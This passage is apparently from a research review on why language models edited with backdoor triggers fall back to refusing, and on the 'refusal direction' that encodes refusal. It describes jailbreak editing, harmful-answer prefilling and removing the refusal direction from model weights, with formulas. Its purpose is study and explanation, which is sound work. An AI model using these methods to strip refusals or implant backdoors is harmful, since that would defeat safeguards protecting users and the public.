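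On the weak-edit reading, the model returns to refusing because of how the edit was made. The editor chose a value that made a few opening words, such as "Sure", likely, without accounting for later tokens. Fallback would then reveal little about refusal, because an edit fitted only to an opening would tend to fade regardless of the behavior it was meant to replace.

Factual edits give the weak-edit reading some support, because they also failed much more often when Yang and colleagues let edited models write full answers, even though no safety training opposed those edits. Jiang and colleagues found that under the earlier methods, attention to the trigger dropped quickly after the first tokens, as one would expect if the edit's influence were fading. Attention scores show where a model draws information from, but a drop in them does not prove that the refusal came back for that reason.

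Giving an unedited model the start of a compliant answer tests how often such an opening leads to harmful output without any change to the weights. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of harmful answers and let it continue. It produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases with 5 tokens supplied and in 57.0% with 40. The four earlier editing methods had success rates of 52% to 74% on the same model. The edits thus did somewhat better than a supplied opening, but the difference is too small to show that they had a lasting effect on the rest of the answer.

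The comparison is rough, since the prompts and judges differed, and the opening tokens of a real harmful answer probably make compliance more likely than a bare "Sure" does. The unedited model also did not continue 43% to 58% of the harmful answers it was given, so something in the model still worked against compliance after the opening. The weak-edit reading explains why the edit stops helping, but it explains why the model then refuses only if there is some such resistance.

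That resistance is harder to reconcile with the prevailing account of safety training. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models over the course of harmful answers, and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. It fits the training data, because people who write sample refusals do not write answers that begin harmfully and then stop. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the finding as established. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, an edit that made the model start to comply should be enough to keep it complying, and a burst of refusal words at the 20th token would be surprising.

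Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, report results closer to the shallow account. After 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates on one standard set of prompts fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, in both recent and older models. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, whereas Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful. This difference may explain why the result looks inconsistent with the half of cases in which Llama 2 produced no harmful output. A model that drifts into vague or harmless text would count as safe in Qi and colleagues' experiment but as not refusing in Zhang and colleagues'.

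The same work also provides the best support for the broad-refusal reading. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal states at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. It was consistently less accurate when it used the last token the model had written. Well-aligned models usually returned to refusing when they continued from the inserted marker, even after hundreds of harmful tokens.

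A model can therefore retain the information that an answer is harmful while writing that answer. This fits the idea that the basis for refusing remains after a model starts to comply. It does not show that models return to refusing unaided, since these models mostly kept complying until the marker appeared. They were also unedited, and nobody has shown that the same signal is present in a backdoored model when it switches from complying to refusing.

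The two readings lead to different predictions for an edit that is just as local but targets more than the opening. Such an edit should rarely fall back if the earlier edits were merely weak, but fallback should persist if refusal is broadly represented. The edit that also targeted refusal comes closest to testing this, and its results are mixed. Its fallback rate was on average 11 points below the lowest rate among the earlier methods, so part of the problem was what those methods targeted. On the 3-billion-weight Llama model, however, it fell back more often than JailbreakEdit on all three sets of prompts, though it also succeeded more often. The remaining fallbacks could be actual returns to refusal or disclaimers in answers that complied.

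## What brings the refusal back

An edited model that agrees and then refuses must favor refusal more strongly at the tenth or twentieth token than it did at the first. Four mechanisms could cause this: ordinary recomputation at each new token, later layers that restore the old response, compensation for a disabled component, and a restart prompted by the text already written. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on facts or off-topic answers, so it shows what language models can do but doesn't establish which mechanism causes an edited model to refuse.

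### New tokens bring new keys

A ROME-style edit changes the output for other keys only to the extent that they overlap with the trigger's key. When the model writes the twelfth token of its answer, for example, each edited layer computes a new key from that token and the information attention has brought to its position. There is no particular reason for this key to overlap with the trigger's, so the edited matrix returns almost the same output as the original would.

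The edit can still reach the twelfth token indirectly, because attention in later layers can read the altered vector at the trigger. But an attention head's weights add up to 1 over all the positions it reads, and the model recomputes them for every new token. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 20-token prompt would give one trigger token 5% of the weight at the end of the prompt and 2.5% once the answer was 20 tokens long. Real heads are far more selective, but Jiang and colleagues also measured a drop in attention to the trigger.

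The harmful request also stays in the prompt, where attention can access it at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request adds 3 points toward refusal at each token, while the edit subtracts 5 points at the first token and 2 at the twelfth. The total is −2 at the first token, so the model complies, and +1 at the twelfth, so it refuses even though no component has reacted to the edit.

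Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafetyEdit* that intervening at only a few prompt positions controlled refusal far less than intervening across the prompt. This is consistent with refusal drawing on many positions at once.

Recomputation requires no special mechanism, since every transformer does it. It explains why an edit's advantage can shrink, but it assumes that the model still favors refusal after an agreeable opening, which has to be shown separately.

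### Later layers that restore the old answer

Facts that an edit has replaced can also come back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call superficial editing, where an edit works on a plain prompt but fails when certain text precedes it. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama 3 model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but goes back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

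Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of lead-in text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, AlphaEdit scored 100% for efficacy, yet 72.5% of its edits reverted after the Wikipedia summary, compared with 55% for ROME. With the question as lead-in, 29% to 40% of edits reverted, depending on which of the seven methods was used. The researchers built the test from cases in which an edited model had already gone back to the old answer, so these figures don't estimate how often edits revert in general.

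To find out why the lead-in brings back the old answer, they ran the edited model on the plain prompt and copied in internal states from the run with the lead-in, one at a time. Copying the state at the last subject token had its effect in the early layers, where it mainly made the new answer less likely. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt had its effect in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one. So the lead-in both weakened the edit where it acts and brought in the old answer in later layers.

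Attention appeared to bring back the old answer. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early to convert the output of individual components into token probabilities. Some late attention layers raised the probability of the old answer, while the MLPs lowered it. The researchers then zeroed the output of the attention heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10% under the logit lens.

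In the Llama 3 model edited with ROME, this cut the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models, each edited with ROME and with MEMIT, the probability of the old answer fell by between 16 and 25 percentage points, but it remained higher than that of the new answer in all six cases. The heads therefore account for only part of the reversion.

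Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into directions and removed the tenth that contributed most to the old answer. That alone lowered the old answer's probability by 8 to 13 points. They found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-weight model trained to forget certain information. The supposedly forgotten answers came back with a probability of 54.0%, and removing the top tenth of directions lowered it to 29.0%.

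For the edited facts, all three lead-ins are about the old answer and normally name it, so the heads may be copying "Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. In both cases a later layer overrides an edit made in an earlier one, but only retrieval would show that the old association survived the edit.

A harmful request could play the same role as the lead-in, because it stays in the context and tends to prompt the response that the edit was meant to replace. The comparison is loose, since the facts reverted at the first word of the answer, after someone had changed the prompt, whereas fallback happens partway through an answer to an unchanged prompt. Still, nobody trained these models to resist edits to a president's name. If ordinary facts like that revert, then a refusal that comes back is weak evidence for the most ambitious version of the broad-refusal reading,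 in which safety training has some special capacity to recover.

### Compensation for a disabled component

When researchers disable part of a language model, its output often changes less than they expect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, examined this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled one layer's attention by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining layer added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

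In examples from "The Hydra Effect", a later attention layer added more than usual to the leading answer's score after an earlier one had lost its function. Some late MLPs that normally lower this score also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

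Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary text from the training data. They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's own contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in several families of models, but it rarely made up the whole loss and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct answer scored higher without the head than with it.

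Part of this self-repair comes from arithmetic. Before the final step, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so division turns its second entry into 4/5 = 0.8. If the 3 is removed, the length drops to 4 and the second entry becomes 4/4 = 1, which is a quarter larger even though nothing in the model compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They add that disabling a component puts the model into states that real inputs may never produce, and that some apparent repair could be a by-product of this.

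Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the components credited with repair are doing what they always do. They gave four chat models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that decided the verdict. Instead of switching this signal off, they turned it down by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its full reverse (λ = −1), and measured what other components contributed to the correct verdict at each level. The contribution E of a component followed a straight line:

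E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is zero, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope works against the signal. For example, if own is 0.5, γ is −2 and the signal is 1 in the intact model, the component contributes −1.5 there and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The contribution rises only because the component no longer offsets the signal, but a researcher who looked only at those two points would conclude that a backup had switched on.

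Of 81 components downstream of the signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. These predictions are better evidence of a linear response than the fit is, because a backup that switched on at some threshold would produce a bend. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their experiment, so they disagree with Rushing and Nanda about the cause, though both groups warn against interpreting the effect as deliberate repair.

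The argument is persuasive for the task studied, which had a one-word answer. The study chose the 81 components because their weights favored or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The proportion of opposing components could be quite different on other tasks, and the study leaves longer answers as an open question.

Self-repair is a poor explanation for fallback. These experiments all removed something, whereas an edit that makes a model say "Sure" adds a new output at one place and leaves the components behind refusal intact, so there is nothing to repair. Self-repair also happens within the computation of a single token, as the model runs through its layers, so it should oppose the edit as much at the first token as at the twentieth. The kind of constant opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe might make an agreeable opening harder to produce, but it would not by itself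 delay the refusal.

### Restarts after a wrong turn

Some models change course partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated subject at every token. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts.

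In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, because the steering boosted a feature for body positions. While the steering was still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. Another language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

With steering, the 70-billion-weight model made more than one attempt in only 7.4% of answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all answers. Without steering, McKenzie and colleagues saw no restarts in 7,892 answers.

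McKenzie and colleagues next looked for features whose activity differed when an answer did not match its question, and found 26. Setting all of them to zero cut the share of answers with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing randomly chosen features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts, so the effect seems specific to that set. But about three quarters of the repeated attempts remained, and about half of the 26 features were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so they do not claim to have found a circuit that monitors the model's output.

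A further test showed that the text alone can set off a restart. The same model, now without steering, continued from the beginnings of off-topic answers that the steered model had gone on to correct. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. Its attempts to correct itself succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the steered model. The model would not need to detect steering internally to produce this result, since it could simply be continuing from text that had plainly gone wrong.

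It is less clear why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself. The judge gave steered answers an average of 8.7 points when they had no earlier text, 30.4 when they continued from a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 when they followed the model's own correction. A relevant passage of the same length therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

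When an edited model writes "Sure, here is a poem encouraging people to join" an extremist group, that text could itself prompt the model to change course. But the four smaller models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, including the Llama-3.1-8B that Jiang and colleagues also edited, improved on a first attempt in fewer than 1% of answers, so it is doubtful that the same process is behind most fallbacks. A harmful opening might prompt a refusal more often, because models are trained much more heavily to refuse than to correct an off-topic explanation. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer models toward harmful content, and they list that case as open.

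### How deep safety training goes

Recomputation can bring a refusal back only if the model still leans toward refusing once the answer is under way. The theory of shallow alignment suggests that it hardly does. Qi and colleagues based it on the gap between chat models and their base models, which they measured at each token of a harmful answer as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

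The sum runs over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the chat model and q is its probability in the base model. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

They also showed why training might stop there. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token, so a model can make the answer almost impossible by blocking the first token alone. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalized for how it would continue one.

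Starting an answer with a refusal also makes a model without safety training look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful output on 68.6% of harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining how text that begins with a refusal usually continues.

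The chat model can still return to refusing later in the answer, even where its divergence from the base model is low. A hypothetical vocabulary with only two tokens, "sorry" and "continue", shows how. At the first position, the chat model gives "sorry" a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, so the divergence is 2.2 (with natural logarithms). At a later position, the probabilities are 3% and 0.1%, and the divergence is only 0.07. But if those later probabilities hold for 18 tokens in a row and the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the chat model will write "sorry" at least once in 42% of answers, and the base model in 2%. One "sorry" may be enough to turn the answer into a refusal, given how strongly refusing phrases steered even the base model. If the software always picks the most likely token, the refusal can return only at a position where a refusing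 token is the most likely one.

*Any-Depth Alignment* gives more direct evidence that something persists. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless answers at different depths and found them hard to separate immediately after the prompt. As the text grew longer, the answers became easier to tell apart at the inserted turn marker and harder at the last token the model had written.

This contrast matters for fallback because a model in normal use continues from its last token, without such a marker. Ordinary generation seems to make little use of the information that an answer is harmful. Without the marker, Gemma-2-9B refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four prompt sets after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in more than 95% of cases,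 even after 500 tokens.

A model can recognize harm without refusing. In a DeepSeek model, the classifier still detected nearly all harmful answers, but inserting the marker was less effective at restoring refusals. A classifier can also succeed by detecting a text's subject, so its accuracy shows that the model has information that distinguishes harmful answers, but not that it judges them to be wrong. The refusals that follow the marker are better evidence of that judgment because the model is acting on the information.

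The training method also affects how deep the effect of training reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models without working safety training and taught them to refuse again using pairs of safe and unsafe answers. One version of each model received the pairs in random order. Another received them in three stages, from easy to hard, and progress in each stage was measured against the model from the previous stage.

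Kumar and colleagues then went through 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much the training had suppressed each token:

suppression = log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, standard training made a token about 27 times less likely than before, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. So even standard training had a substantial effect well beyond the opening. Staged training also helped when the researchers forced answers to begin with harmful text. Llama 3 complied in 29.1% of cases instead of 41.6%, and Qwen3 in 23.5% instead of 60.0%.

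These results fit shallow alignment less well than they first appear to, but they do not refute it. Suppression measures one unsafe token at a time, while KL divergence compares all possible next tokens, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Training on pairs also directly lowers the probability of unsafe answers, and the probability taken from an unsafe token may go to harmless text rather than a refusal. The standard version had an average suppression of 3.3 and still complied with 34% to 60% of the forced openings, depending on the model. Suppression can therefore last for a hundred tokens and still often fail to prevent compliance.

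### Why the 10th to the 27th token

Jiang and colleagues found a rise in refusal words between the 10th and the 27th token. The strict form of shallow alignment does not explain this rise, but the rise is compatible with the weaker claim that most of the effect of safety training comes early in the response.

A lasting internal signal of harm makes a later refusal possible, but it does not predict this timing either. The signal Zhang and colleagues describe grows clearer as the answer gets longer, yet the models refuse less and less often unless someone inserts the marker. If the signal alone caused the fallback to refusal, the models should still refuse at the 50th and 100th tokens.

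If the model keeps recomputing whether to refuse and has a weak but lasting tendency to do so, refusal should return in roughly this range. The edit is strongest at the first tokens, where it outweighs the request. A little later its influence has faded, but the answer so far is only an agreeable clause that restates the request and contains nothing harmful, so refusing is still a natural way to continue. Once the model has written a few sentences of harmful content, continuing becomes more likely than refusing, as it does when researchers supply the beginning of a harmful answer. Refusal is therefore most likely after the edit has faded and before the harmful content begins. The sample answers that turned back after 10 to 16 words did so at that point.

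The account does not explain why the numbers are 10 and 27, which probably depend on the length of the opening clause, but it does lead to testable predictions. An edit whose influence lasted longer should delay the refusal or prevent it, and a model with stronger suppression at later tokens, like those that Kumar and colleagues trained in stages, should return to refusing more often after the same edit. Researchers could also adapt McKenzie and colleagues' control by giving the edited model's agreeable opening to the unedited model, without the trigger, and seeing where it refuses. If it refuses at the same tokens and equally often, the edit has stopped contributing by then, and the request and the text so far are enough to bring the refusal back.

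## The refusal direction and the weights that write it

Removing one direction can suppress refusal, while localized edits often fail to. This difference depends on what the direction represents and how many weights write it.

### Removing one direction

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the residual stream over each group just before the answer begins, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get d. The refusal direction r is d scaled to a length of 1. For example, if the harmful average were (3, 5) and the harmless one (0, 1), d would be (3, 4), which has length 5, and r would be (0.6, 0.8).

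To remove the direction, a method called directional ablation replaces each internal state h, at every layer and token position, with

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

The number rᵀh is the component of h along r. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting 2r from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. The subtraction doesn't change components at right angles to r. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues instead added d at one layer, which shifts a harmless request by the average distance between the two groups.

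The same removal can go into the weights, if every writer W becomes

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input x, the new output W′x is the old output Wx without its component along r. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so it has no component along r either. For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose two writers output (1, 2) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 1). Their components along r are 2.2 and −0.2. Removing them leaves (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.12, −0.84), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same vector as removing the component from (2, 1) directly. Later layers therefore read the same input whether the edit is made to the weights or to the residual stream, and the same argument applies at each layer. This holds only if the edit covers every writer, because an unedited one could add a component along r.

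Directional ablation makes a rank-one update to each matrix it edits, as ROME does. ROME's update has a large effect only on keys that overlap with k*, whereas directional ablation removes the refusal direction from the matrix's output for every input.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, since removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because Llama 2 could still refuse without r when its system prompt called for caution. In a further test on 159 harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with r removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. For the 70-billion-weight version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model, whose system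 prompt is minimal, gave harmful answers to 74.8% of the requests without the prompt and 79.2% with it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompts explains the whole difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen models.

### How many directions there are

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed the idea of a single direction. Instead of averaging internal states, they trained directions to have the desired effects: removing one should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave other answers alone. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of N dimensions contains every vector of the form

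λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. With two dimensions, this is a quarter of a plane.

The search produced cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension rose, more of the 256 directions sampled from each cone worked poorly, and the decline was faster in smaller models.

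Directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the model's internal states unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They trained directions to approximate this independence and found several that suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did, though each additional one tended to work less well. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the direction found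 by subtraction.

Removing only one of these directions changes refusal behavior, which would not happen if each could sustain refusal by itself. Their contributions instead seem to add up to a total that has to be large enough for the model to refuse.

An invented example shows how that produces a cone. Suppose a model computes two quantities, x and y, and refuses when x + y is above 1. A harmful request has the values (1, 1) and a harmless one has (0, 0). Removing x from the harmful request leaves a total of exactly 1, so the model complies, and removing y does the same. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between the positive x and y axes, leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the model also complies. But removing (0.8, −0.6), which lies outside that quarter of the plane, leaves (0.84, 1.12), and the model still refuses. The representation has two dimensions, but removing any one of infinitely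 many directions in it is enough to stop the refusal.

In work on truthfulness, Wang and Veitch found that a strong enough intervention can succeed in places the model does not ordinarily use. A direction found by training also has this weakness. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on target answers they had produced by removing or adding the original direction. They did show that text can affect one of the independent directions. When they added adversarial text to prompts, optimized partly to weaken that direction, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction. This test does not show that ordinary requests affect the direction.

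### Different refusals, similar control

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) went back to subtraction and applied it to 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were a person.

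In Gemma 2, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Some pairs were almost at right angles. Part of the similarity may come from subtracting the same harmless average to compute most of the directions. If three averages have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, subtracting the third from each of the other two gives vectors with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

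Adding the directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. With any of the 11, Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while others led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers. Refusal rates can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off at weaker strengths.

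The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. On a mixed set of prompts that the models had refused, removing a direction from a single category turned 0% to 74% of refusals into other responses, depending on the category and the model. Removing a single direction calculated from all 11 categories changed 70% to 87% of refusals. In a separate breakdown, removing a safety direction nearly ended refusals about safety but left refusal rates of 30% to 50% in the other categories. That breakdown is hard to reconcile with the mixed set, where removing the main safety direction changed at most 14% of refusals. Still, the result for the combined direction is good evidence that different refusals share a large component.

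Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. They found a small core of features that recurred across kinds of refusal, and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few. This could explain the results, because adding any of the directions would activate the shared core, while the specific features would affect how the refusal is phrased.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, and measures this for refusal. Adding directions should help up to that number but do little beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent, so breaking the model does not count as suppressing refusal.

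In tests with one, two, three and five directions, one was enough for safety refusals in both the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Different ways of calculating the direction gave distinct vectors that controlled refusal comparably well, which is consistent with a cone of refusal directions.

The result changed when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even one to explain nuclear fission. Five directions did not reliably control these instructed refusals. Removing them had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it altered the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The directions that controlled safety refusals also had little effect on instructed refusals.

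The two kinds of refusal can use almost the same words, but a model told to refuse everything is following an instruction. Suppressing that refusal may require interfering with how the model follows instructions generally, which would explain the incoherent answers. This might also help explain Llama 2's behavior with its system prompt, although an instruction to refuse only harmful requests did not protect the two models that Wang and colleagues tested.

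The failure with five directions is weaker evidence than the success with one, because a better direction for instructed refusal may exist. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from prompts and the instructed-refusal directions from prompts with completed answers, so the methods differed as well as the behaviors. They also removed the directions only in the middle third of the layers.

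These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Wollschläger and colleagues counted the directions that can affect refusal, Joad and colleagues compared the directions that arise from different prompts, and Wang and colleagues asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. A representation can have many dimensions and still be controlled through one, as in the example with x and y.

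### Recognizing harm and refusing

One group of prompts used to compute r contains harmful requests that the model refuses, and the other contains harmless requests that it accepts. Because the groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, subtraction cannot show which difference r captures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

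They compared internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position and other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The earlier position thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse. *HARC* (2026) notes that the direction Arditi and colleagues extracted comes from the later position.

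The pattern could also arise because the model changes its assessment of harm between the two positions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reversed the usual link between harm and refusal, because recognizing harm now required an agreeable word. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

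The first result is convincing, because a direction that merely promoted refusal would have pushed the answer the other way. The second is ambiguous, because the refusal direction may have left the assessment unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or may only have made "No" more likely. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) helps distinguish these explanations. It asked a reasoning model to help with a classification task and steered the model in two ways. Steering against compliance produced a refusal ("I cannot assist") rather than a verdict, while steering against perceived harmfulness produced the verdict that the text was safe.

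Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A plausible explanation is that the model detects several kinds of harm separately and converts them into a common refusal signal. Removing r would then block that signal but leave much of the harm detection intact.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model and tested it on prompts that had persuaded the model to comply. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also persisted after a model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

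### Which weights write the direction

Each attention and MLP module adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can measure how much each module contributes to the refusal direction r. They compare the module's average output on harmful and harmless prompts and measure how much of the difference lies along r. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) did this for four models with 2 to 24 billion weights.

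Attention modules made the largest individual contributions in all four, and the MLPs' contributions were smaller and more spread out. The MLPs tended to write toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention modules did so mainly on harmful ones. In the Qwen3 model, two MLPs wrote against refusal on balance.

Siu and colleagues then removed r from the outputs of selected modules. In each model, removing r from a subset of 28% to 48% of the modules and embeddings before a chosen layer produced 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the whole stream at that layer. Removing r from all the other modules and embeddings produced only 1.6% and 3.3% of the full effect in two models, but 17.8% and 34.6% in the other two. The components that write r therefore contribute unequally to its effect, and some models have more redundancy than others.

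Leaving any one module in the initial, larger set unedited barely reduced the effect, so a single module could not restore refusal by itself. Some single omissions did matter after Siu and colleagues had reduced the set. Repeated searches returned slightly different subsets that shared a core of 8 to 12 modules, so the list for each model is one of several that work.

Refusal shows similar redundancy at the level of neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for choosing the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal in four models. The methods agreed on only 3% to 6% of the neurons that either selected, about ten times the overlap expected by chance, yet interventions based on either set could make a model refuse. As with the facts that Hase and colleagues edited, many different sets of weights can evidently produce the behavior, so neither set of neurons is necessarily the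 one that safety training used.

The signal does not depend on attention either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped a refusal direction from a transformer into a Mamba model, which carries information between tokens without attention. Removing the mapped direction suppressed refusal in the Mamba model, but removing a random direction did not.

The clearest decomposition comes from *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026), which studied a much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash. This mixture-of-experts model has 320 billion weights, and most of its layers have 288 MLPs, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router activates eight of them, and one additional shared expert is always active.

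Shi and colleagues divided the weights that write to the residual stream into three groups: attention, the routed experts, and a "dense" group containing the shared experts and the few ordinary MLPs. They removed r from the outputs of every combination of groups and tested the model on 256 harmful prompts. Before any edits, the model refused 94.9% of these prompts.

Editing attention alone lowered the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points, editing the dense group by 1.6, and editing the experts by 14.8. These effects add up to 20.3 points, but editing all three together lowered the rate by 77.6. The remaining 57.3 points, or 74% of the joint effect, appeared only when the edits were combined.

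The result depends on r and not just on the size of the intervention. In a separate test on two sets of prompts, removing r cut refusal from 99% to 32% on one set and from 92% to 19% on the other. Removing a random direction at right angles to r left refusal at 99% and 92%, although Shi and colleagues tried only one random direction.

They also found that editing the writers reduced refusal to 17%, while removing r only at the end of each layer reduced it to 27%. A likely reason for the difference is that the MLP reads what attention has just written in the same layer, and may convert part of that signal into a form that no longer lies along r before the layer ends. If so, r is a signal that later components use, not just a by-product of refusal.

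### Many writers, one shared signal

A toy example shows why separate edits can do so little. Suppose that three writers contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 to the refusal direction, for a total of 3.0, and that the model refuses when the total is above 0.7. Removing any one contribution leaves at least 1.8, and removing any two leaves at least 0.8, so the model stops refusing only when all three are removed. An experimenter who tested the writers one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

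The toy example is also consistent with the explanation that fallback happens by recomputation, if a localized edit reverses one writer's contribution only for the trigger's key. Measuring the component along r at each token of an edited model's answer would test this explanation.

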